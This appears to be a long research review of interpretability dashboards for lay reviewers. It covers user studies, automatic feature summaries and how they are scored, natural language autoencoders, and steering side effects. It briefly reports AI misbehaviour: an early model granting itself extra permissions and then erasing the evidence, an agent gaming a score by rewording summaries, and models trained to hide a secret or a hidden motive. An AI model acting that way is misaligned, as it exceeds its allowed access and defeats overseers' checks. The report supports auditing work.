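The team's second experiment, in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, added the missing comparison. Participants predicted six of a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated how it had behaved. Everyone did this once without a display. The second time, 81 people again had none, 85 had a static display based on the system prompt, and 80 had one that updated after every message and kept a history of each trait.

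The researchers measured error as the typical distance between a person's ratings and the chatbot's average scores over the conversation. People who saw either display made smaller errors than those who saw none (*d* = 0.36), and errors were smaller with the changing display than with the static one (*d* = 0.32). The benefit came mostly in conversations with a role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more than an ordinary assistant's.

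These effects are modest. A larger problem is that the display showed people the same scores that the researchers then used as the right answers, so participants may have learned to read the display without learning anything about the chatbot. The researchers correctly reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, which no single reading gave them. But someone who has watched the empathy reading stay low for ten minutes can rate the chatbot's empathy low without understanding the model.

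Results from the first session, when nobody had a display, cast doubt on the score. People's ratings after chatting were further from the scores than their predictions beforehand. On a scale from −1 to 1, the error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. The researchers conclude that reading a model's output doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. But ten minutes with a chatbot ought to improve someone's idea of how it behaves, and the same result would appear if the score measured something other than behaviour.

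One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and breaking into audiobook narration. The participant looked at the display but decided to judge from the text, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest empathy rating, although its empathy score had been negative on every turn. The researchers present this as a large error, though they accept that the replies read as supportive on the surface. For a reviewer who has to decide whether users will be treated kindly, the replies are better evidence than the score. The score could still reflect something that would affect later conversations, but the experiment didn't test for that.

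In another case, the score matched the text, but the static display was misleading. The display indicated mild empathy, while the participant found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The score had dropped to −0.65 when the conversation turned to personal finance, a change that a static display couldn't show.

The follow-up also measured overconfidence. People without a display became more confident during the study that they could predict the chatbot (up 0.41 points on a 7-point scale), while those with one showed no increase. This is encouraging because false confidence is one of the main dangers of lay review, but a significant rise in one group and no significant rise in the others doesn't by itself prove that the groups differ.

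The simplest way to resolve the main doubt would be to have independent raters read the conversations and score the traits without seeing any internal readings. If people who had used the display also gave scores closer to those ratings, they would have learned something about behaviour from the display.

### Earlier experiments on explanations

Researchers have spent longer studying a related question, whether explaining an AI's answer helps people decide when to follow it. The main danger is overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or leaving it a decision it shouldn't make. Experiments on this question put people in a similar position to dashboard users, giving them extra information about how a system works and asking them to spot its mistakes, although they didn't use dashboards of activations.

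In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. In the first, with 1,250 people, some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its estimate. The model used two facts about the apartment for some participants and eight for others. A further group had no model. The two versions gave the same estimates for nearly all the apartments, so the groups with a model differed only in how the researchers presented it.

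People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments they were no more inclined than others to follow those estimates, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced it. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results.

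The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates and again removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the model's details had distracted people from the odd apartment. A reviewer studying a coloured chart of traits could miss a strange reply in the same way.

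Technical training doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes, a tool that charted how the model used each fact, and data with planted faults. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six faults, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. To create one fault, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38. One participant who saw the resulting spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

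Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important facts appeared the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready to use as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicions. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score on its axis meant. Those with more experience of machine learning read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Without training, non-technical reviewers would probably do no better, but the survey didn't include any.

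### When explanations help

Explanations can also improve people's decisions considerably. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants used AI predictions to help them answer questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for applicants to American law schools.

| Help given | Correct overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
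|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction with its probability | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. When people saw only its prediction, they did worse than if they had always copied it. When they saw a language model's explanation, they did better than the AI alone and recovered from more of its mistakes, though they still failed to recover from more than half of them.

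*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a smaller and less balanced benefit. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the researchers warn against concluding that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In the same experiment, people overrode incorrect advice measurably less often when it was broken down into its components. Extra detail also made people less critical in the apartment experiments.

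According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a 2024 study found that people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations increased people's confidence in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The LSAT result was probably good because people could check the explanations. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text. A reviewer who sees only "sycophancy 60%" has nothing to check it against. Designers could put sample replies next to each reading so that the reviewer can see whether the replies are sycophantic.

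Some direct evidence suggests that examples improve people's judgement. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which non-experts judged cases with an AI's help, using tables of data in one task and text in the other. Showing them similar past cases improved their accuracy in both tasks. Highlighting the parts of the input that mattered to the AI did not improve accuracy overall, and in the table task people did worse with highlighting than with no AI at all. By analogy, a dashboard could show what earlier chatbots with similar readings said, though nobody has tested this.

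The order of work also seems to matter. The apartment formula didn't mislead participants who had already made their own estimates, and a warning about the unusual case protected those who hadn't. So reviewers should write down their own judgement of a conversation before they open the dashboard. The software could warn them when a conversation is unlike those used to build the readings, for example because it is much longer or in another language. The eight-fact formula produced the worst results of any version in the apartment experiments, so it is safer to start with a few readings and let reviewers ask for more.

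All of this comes from comparing studies with different tasks and participants, so a company should treat it as a list of things to try in its own test.

### Including wrong readings in the test

A company's test should include cases in which the dashboard is known to be wrong, and report the results for those cases separately. Suppose reviewers judge 100 chatbots, and the dashboard is right about 80 of them (the numbers are again invented). Without the dashboard, reviewers correctly judge 56 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20, or 70% of each group. With it, they correctly judge 72 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20. Their overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, but they now misjudge 16 of the 20 chatbots that the dashboard gets wrong, up from 6. If those 16 include the dangerous chatbots, the company is worse off.

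The rearranged charts in the data-science survey suggest another safeguard, which is to show a third group of reviewers a dashboard with readings from a different chatbot. If this group finds the dashboard just as helpful and approves just as many chatbots as the group with the real readings, both groups are responding to the presence of a dashboard and not to its content. The company should tell the third group about the substitution afterwards and should not count its approvals towards a real release.

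Finding enough reviewers is a practical obstacle. A test with two separate groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.36² = 121 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.36, and few companies can call on 242 clinicians. A company needs far fewer if each reviewer judges many chatbots, half with the dashboard and half without, because each person's results with the dashboard are then compared with their own results without it. Reviewers may apply what they learn from the dashboard to the cases without it, so the company should vary the order and check whether the order affects the results. It should also repeat the test after a few months of use, when the novelty has worn off and reviewers may have become better at reading the dashboard or more inclined to accept what it shows.

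## How plain-language summaries of model features are written and scored

A dashboard can show features to a non-technical reviewer only if each one has a name. Language models write almost all of the names, because there are too many features for people to name. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the internals of models, lets visitors search more than 50 million features and similar units. At a minute each, naming them would take one person about 400 working years.

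### From passages to a summary

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the writing and scoring of explanations in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They studied single neurons in GPT-2, using GPT-4, a newer and much larger model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on text on which the neuron was active. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on each token of a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

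Most of the explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested the explanations and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

Features from sparse autoencoders are easier to describe than neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version of the process for these features, and it has become a common standard. The process starts by finding the tokens on which a feature fires, meaning those where its strength is above zero.

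1. **Collect.** The software runs the model over a large body of text, here 10 million tokens, and records where each feature fires. In one set of 131,000 features, about 15% never fired on this text at all, so it contained nothing from which to summarise them.
2. **Select.** For each feature it picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two each.
3. **Describe.** A language model sees the passages with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description of what they share. In a worked example in the prompt, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the model answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."
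4. **Score.** A language model receives the summary with a mixture of passages and tries to tell which ones make the feature fire.

Describing a million features this way cost about $200. The prompt also instructs the model to be concise, allows it to leave out uninformative examples and forbids it to list several possible interpretations. These instructions help make labels readable, but they remove any sign of doubt. A reviewer who sees "common idioms" can't tell whether the pattern was obvious or the label was one of several plausible interpretations.

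The choice of passages also shapes the summary. Many pipelines use only the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues found that these led to a summary about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of strengths led to a summary that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 93% instead of 74% at telling firing passages from others. For another feature, the strongest passages were plainly about food, but the wider selection produced a vague summary about prepositions and possession that scored little better than guessing.

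Neuronpedia offers several of these methods, so one feature can have several summaries. Its *np_max-act-logits* method gives the summarising model 24 tokens around the feature's strongest firing, along with the ten words the feature makes more likely in the output. One language model summarised a feature in Google's small Gemma 2 model as "con", and another summarised it as "science/tech". The passage displayed with both summaries is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so "con" describes part of a word and "science/tech" describes the subject of the text. Someone who saw only "science/tech" on a dashboard would have no reason to suspect that the feature might respond to part of a word.

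Neuronpedia can display scores for summaries, but many summaries have none. For example, its page for the first neuron in a small GPT-2 model has two summaries, one about names of people and places and one about a particular basketball player and strings of repeated numerals. Both are marked "No Scores".

### What a score of 80% covers

Suppose a scoring model reads a summary and 40 passages. The feature fires in 20 of them, and the scorer marks 16 of those as matching the summary. It also marks 4 of the 20 in which the feature doesn't fire. It was therefore right about 16 of 20 passages in each group, or 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates:

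(16/20 + 16/20) / 2 = 80%

Researchers call this a detection score, because the scorer has to detect which passages make the feature fire. Guessing would give 50%. In one large set of Gemma features, Paulo and colleagues found a median of 74%, with the middle half of scores between 63% and 85%, so 80% is respectable. But with only 20 passages in each group, chance can move the score by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Neuronpedia's similar *eleuther_fuzz* score uses 100 passages in each group, which reduces this to about 6 points.

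The choice of passages in which the feature doesn't fire matters as much as their number. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this software, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The scorer first compares the firing passages with random text, then with near misses, such as sentences about a bus stop. The table shows invented results for three summaries.

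| Summary | Firing passages marked | Random passages marked | Score | Near misses marked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 20 of 20 | 50% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 20 | 100% |

The summary that is far too broad gets a perfect score when it is tested against random passages, because few of them contain "stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest taking the comparison passages from similar features.

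A good score also doesn't mean that the feature fires whenever the summary fits. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text. If 100 out of 100,000 passages make a feature fire, a scorer with the error rates from the 80% example would mark 80 of those 100 and 19,980 of the other 99,900 as fitting the summary. Only 0.4% of the marked passages would make the feature fire. A reviewer reading a conversation about medication safety may well find that the "medication safety" feature stays at zero.

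The score leaves out several other things a reviewer might assume it includes:

- **Weaker firings.** If the test uses only the strongest passages, the score applies only to those. Summaries written from the strongest passages became less accurate as the firing got weaker.
- **Other languages.** Feldhus and Kopf note that most of this research uses English text. A score from English passages is no evidence about what the feature does in Spanish.
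- **Long conversations.** Paulo and colleagues don't expect 32-token passages to capture a feature that depends on much longer text. Such a feature might follow a user's growing distress over twenty messages.
- **Effects on output.** The test measures when the feature fires, and nobody changes the feature to see what the model then writes.

### Generating text, changing the feature and comparing the scores

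A generation score reverses the detection test. A language model writes new passages from the summary, and researchers measure whether they make the feature fire more than random text does. Summaries that are too broad score poorly. For example, passages written from "the word 'stop'" would include bus stops and full stops, which do not make the "don't stop" feature fire. A summary that is too narrow can still score well, since every passage written from "'stop' after 'don't'" would make the feature fire. Detection has the opposite bias, because a narrow summary misses some passages that make the feature fire.

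Causal scores test what the feature does to the output. In the version by Paulo and colleagues, the model continues some text normally and then again with the feature strengthened. A scoring model reads each continuation and works out how probable the summary is as a description of it:

*S* = average of ln *p*(summary, given the steered text) − average of ln *p*(summary, given the ordinary text)

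If the summary has a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the ordinary text, *S* is ln 4, or about 1.4. A score of zero means that strengthening the feature made the summary no more probable. Researchers have to compare features at the same intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe.

Some features have an obvious effect on the output but no obvious pattern in the input. One feature in Gemma 2 made the model write words related to reputation. It fired wherever such a word was likely to come next, which can happen in text on almost any subject, and the summary of those passages scored only 60% on detection. Among the features Paulo and colleagues tested, those with low scores for predicting the firing tokens tended to have slightly higher causal scores. OpenAI's announcement describes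 a similar gap for neurons: a neuron that fires on full stops might help produce a capital letter next or keep count of sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate summary in both cases.

Even tests of the same thing can disagree. Fuzzing is a variant of detection in which the software highlights some tokens and the scorer judges whether the summary describes them. One feature fired on "is" in certain sentences, and its summary was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The summary scored 90% on fuzzing, since a highlighted "is" fits it. It scored 43% on detection, worse than guessing, because nearly every English passage contains a verb like that.

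The score a reviewer needs depends on the decision. Using a feature to find conversations worth reading requires a good detection score. But a reviewer who wants to turn down a "flattery" feature to make a model more candid needs evidence of how the feature affects the model's behaviour, which even a 95% detection score doesn't provide.

Worse summaries can also score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, asked interpretability researchers to describe 27 features after testing their own prompts and steering the model. On detection, the experts' descriptions averaged 58%, against 85% for the software by Paulo and colleagues. For one feature, the automatic summary was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5%. An expert had noticed that the feature also fired on parts of "thus far" and "to date", and that more complete description scored 59%. Parkhamchuk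 and Payne think the qualifications led the scoring model to make mistakes. They judged the experts' descriptions better by criteria they had set themselves, so the evidence is modest, but it is a reason not to choose between summaries on the score alone.

Newer systems try to write better summaries by experimenting. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe an AI agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them on prompts written for this. They report that its summaries are better than those written in one attempt. Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent, which scored about the same as the standard software but cost thousands of times more, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. The agent also sometimes reworded summaries to raise the score, and in one run it did this 45 times in a row without investigating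 the feature further.

### How often people check

Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 overview of how researchers evaluate descriptions of model features lists 19 studies, seven of which used human judgement. That count is slightly too low, because it omits Paulo and colleagues, who also collected human ratings. Feldhus and Kopf give two reasons why human evaluation is uncommon. Deciding what a component with several meanings does is difficult and expensive, and researchers have mostly written explanations for experts who debug models, not for laypeople.

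Even these studies checked only samples. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 summaries against about 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to fully descriptive. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the scoring method of Bills and colleagues and 0.59 for detection. The method that needs the least computation, which compares the general meaning of the summary and the passage, had a correlation of only 0.32. Fuzzing is therefore a fair substitute for human judgement of whether a summary fits a passage.

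Human ratings of feature summaries have limits. In the most common design, people see passages on which the feature fires strongly and say whether the summary is plausible. They have much the same evidence as the model that wrote the summary, so they are likely to miss the same things. Feldhus and Kopf list only one study in which people judged whether a feature's effect on the output matched its summary. When a dashboard shows a feature summary, it is safest to assume that no person has checked it.

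### Structured descriptions

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free prose with a small formal language. It borrows its name from regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A description consists of a few building blocks:

| Description | What makes the feature fire |
|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | Exactly "color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
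| `[:field color:]` | Anything in the category, such as "red" or "blue" |
| `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | A colour in a political context, as in "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

With the structured method, a language model still writes the description from example passages, but it has less room for padding. One prose summary described the sequence "54" as indicating a year, time or numeric reference often associated with events. The structured version was `[:symbol 54:]`. Structured descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, against 139 for the wordier of two prose methods, and scored about as well. When the researchers generated descriptions of the same feature from different samples of passages, the structured method gave identical results 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the prose methods.

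In a test, 24 people read descriptions of features and wrote three phrases that should make the feature fire and one near miss that shouldn't. They did at least as well with structured descriptions as with prose ones on 9 of 12 features. One feature fired on times followed by "p.m.", and everyone who saw the structured description `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." One person who saw the prose description took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.

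All 24 participants were AI experts, many of whom have probably used regular expressions. They needed little instruction, but a nurse or a lawyer would first have to learn that a "symbol" is an exact string and a "field" is a category. The notation can also look more exact than it is. `[:field musician:]` described a feature that fires on famous names such as Taylor Swift, but most readers would expect it to fire on "guitarist" too. A company could have software turn each pattern into a fixed sentence, such as "a time of day followed immediately by 'p.m.'". That would keep most of the precision without requiring reviewers to read the notation, though the study didn't test it.

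### A passage of text for one activation

In May 2026, Anthropic published work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the tool used in the case of the unexpected Russian replies. An NLA writes a few short paragraphs about a single activation, at one token of one conversation, whereas a feature summary describes one feature across many texts. The method doesn't use a dictionary of features.

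1. The model under study reads some text, and the software takes its activation at one layer and one token.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the same model, receives this activation in its prompt in place of a word and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor, another copy cut off at that layer, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

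The researchers measure how well the reconstruction matches the activation as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the activation's squared distance from the average activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the average is (1, 2) and the reconstruction is (2, 3). The squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, the squared distance from the average is 4 + 4 = 8, and the share explained is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

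An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They began the verbaliser's training by having it imitate these guesses, which is partly why its output reads like a report of someone's thoughts.

Companies mainly use NLAs to audit models, or check them for hidden problems, before release, and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this use as common. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence, and the NLA text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. NLAs may also help to compare two versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues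 (2026) applied the method to models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from those of the original.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a harder test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Investigators without access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one. Most attempts failed even with an NLA. The investigators were also AI agents, so the result doesn't show how well a person would do with the same text.

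Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. It found such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. The researchers read the NLA descriptions at 50 tokens in each response and counted the response if any of them mentioned a test. If one description in a thousand falsely mentioned a test, this rule would flag about 5% of responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

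Reviewers can't read every description. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 200-token reply would produce 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Somebody has to choose which descriptions reviewers see, and can easily pick the most dramatic ones.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

One of Anthropic's own examples shows that an NLA text can contain both useful information and errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next one, the NLA text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the NLA text, changed related words to match, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction, and applied it to the model.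 In about half of the attempts, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the rabbit in the text corresponded to something the model was using. But the same text also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

Training doesn't reliably remove such inventions, because it rewards the description only for helping the reconstructor. If a verbaliser writes "the user is angry" whenever the activation comes from a recipe, the reconstructor, which trains alongside it, can learn that "angry" means recipe. The reconstruction is then excellent even though the description is false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

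*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that came close to producing this imaginary case. The researchers began training an NLA for a small Qwen model on entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's sensible guesses. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the ordinary version, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Anthropic's NLAs are much better than that, largely because they started from plausible guesses rather than because of the reconstruction score.

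Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their NLAs had developed a private code. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so the information lies in the meaning of the text and not in odd choices of words. This rules out a code hidden in the wording, but the descriptions could still be false. If an NLA used "the user is angry" to identify a recipe, the French translation would identify it just as well.

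They also deleted single claims from the descriptions to measure how much the reconstruction worsened. On average, it worsened more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, but the results varied too much to test any particular claim this way. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly level throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness one claim at a time instead of giving the whole description one score.

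Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are right more often than those that appear once. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the summaries for themes. But they could measure these patterns only for claims about the text the model had read, where a reviewer can easily see, for example, that nobody mentioned a white jacket. No one knows how often claims about the model's purpose, such as "an attempt to avoid detection", are false. To support such a claim, a reviewer would need other evidence, such as a log of which files the model deleted and when.

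## Ways a feature summary misleads its reader

A reviewer who sees the feature summary "Olympic athletes" will expect the feature to fire whenever Olympic athletes come up. They may also expect turning the feature down to make the model talk about athletes less. The summary is weak evidence for either expectation, because a language model wrote it from a small set of passages, without data on how the feature behaves elsewhere.

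### The same meaning in another language

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other without losing anything. If a feature fires on a sentence in one alphabet but not the other, the difference can't come from the meaning.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested feature summaries using 300 sentences from news, children's and travel articles, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne ran the sentences through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which autoencoder features were active at the end of each one.

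Karne's first results were encouraging because they showed that many features respond to meaning. Karne measured the overlap between two sentences by dividing the number of features they shared by the number active in either. English sentences and their reworded Russian translations had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each sentence activates 15 features, that means about eight shared features instead of three or four.

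Karne then selected features that had fired on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, and whose Neuronpedia summaries described content, such as "diseases and conditions". Such a summary implies that the feature will also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. The table shows how often the features failed to do so.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
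|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on the Serbian sentences 30.1% of the time on average, about four times the rate for reworded English. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script. The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except the Cyrillic one. A better summarising model didn't help. The gap was almost the same for features summarised by Claude Sonnet and by a cheaper Gemini model.

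The likely cause is the text the model learned from. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in a large public web archive, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Most Serbian online is in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order, although Karne didn't test this explanation directly.

Suppose a bank's dashboard counts conversations in which a "customer complaint" feature fires, and the feature misses as often as the average one at layer 53. If customers made 100 complaints in English and 100 in Serbian Cyrillic, the dashboard would count about 93 of the English ones and 65 of the Serbian ones. A manager would conclude that the Serbian customers were more satisfied, because the label "customer complaint" doesn't show that the feature misses more complaints in Serbian.

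The fourfold gap is probably an overestimate. Karne chose the features because they fired on the English and Russian sentences, which gave those languages an advantage, and describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither script to choose the features. Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a dashboard that takes the highest reading across a whole message might miss less.

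When a feature doesn't fire on a sentence, the model may still have understood it. A more general feature, perhaps one for sport, may have fired instead, but a dashboard that displays only "Olympic athletes" would show nothing. Companies that work only in English have the same problem to a lesser degree, since rewording an English sentence stopped 7–15% of the features from firing.

### What makes a feature fire and what it does

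A summary can describe accurately what makes a feature fire and still be a poor guide to what happens when someone turns it down.

In 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations of single neurons in two ways. They checked whether each neuron fired as its explanation described, and whether changing it had the effect the explanation implied. Even explanations with high confidence scores had little success on the second test, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026). In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same weakness in descriptions of features and proposed describing a feature partly by the words it makes more likely.

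Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two go together. For each feature, they first listed the 20 tokens that its direction most favours in the output. They then gave it two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that also appear in this list.
- The output score shows how much more likely the model is to produce a token from the list when the researchers turn the feature up.

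One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary" but did not make the model say it. Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. When researchers gave the model the opening "She saw a" and turned the feature up, there was no clear effect at first. At a high setting, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

A feature in layer 22 had the opposite profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers turned it up moderately, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. A summary based on what made this feature fire might not have mentioned hair.

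Arad and colleagues sampled 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma 2 and found that few scored high on both detecting input and influencing output. Features in the early layers mostly detected input, and those in the late layers mostly influenced output. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, but they may still have effects, because the output score covers only the next token. In a standard steering test, leaving out features with low output scores raised the average result at one layer from 0.293 to 0.546. A person who picks features by reading summaries of what makes them fire can't tell which ones to leave out.

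Even a feature that scores well on both measures can surprise its user. One feature had "contact" at the top of its list and "lenses" further down. A support manager might turn it up hoping the chatbot would offer customers a phone number. When the researchers turned it up, the model wrote about "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses".

### When a stronger setting has a different effect

Researchers usually check a feature summary by steering with one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call this reading a single cell of a grid. They also tested several strengths, several features at once, and random directions for comparison. Most of their results come from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with further tests on small Gemma and Llama models.

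One Qwen feature was summarised as "AI self-disclaimer" because it was strongest in replies that opened with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model eight questions about its nature, including "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at five strengths, where strength is the amount they added along the feature's direction. For scale, a typical activation in that layer has a length of about 1,577.

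| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 (unchanged) | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was turned up or down, although the summary implied that turning it up would produce more of them. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". A policy team that turned the feature up to make a chatbot more open about being an AI would have got one that talked about its inner life instead.

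The Qwen example is weaker than it first appears. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 had normal word variety and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 at the unchanged setting. Most of the others ended up repeating the same few sentences. The example also did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance for a genuine switch.

The result was cleaner for a similar feature in Gemma. When the researchers turned it down by 200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as usual. From the summary, you would expect the drop in disclaimers but not the switch to "we", so this is better evidence of an unmentioned side effect than of a reversal.

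Nobody knows how common such switches are. A Qwen feature summarised as "humans creating art" showed no switch. Philosophical vocabulary became steadily more common as the researchers strengthened the feature, then dropped slightly at the highest setting. Strengthening another feature only made the model's writing break down. A search through 50 features found no further switches, but Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths where one might have appeared.

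Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen based the feature summary on replies they had collected for the study, whereas ordinary pipelines use a much wider range of text. A summary based on that wider range might have mentioned contemplation.

### Features that do more damage together

Suppose a product manager wants a cooking assistant to stop philosophising. The dashboard offers three relevant features: philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. The manager turns each one down separately, finds the recipes are still fine, and releases a version with all three turned down.

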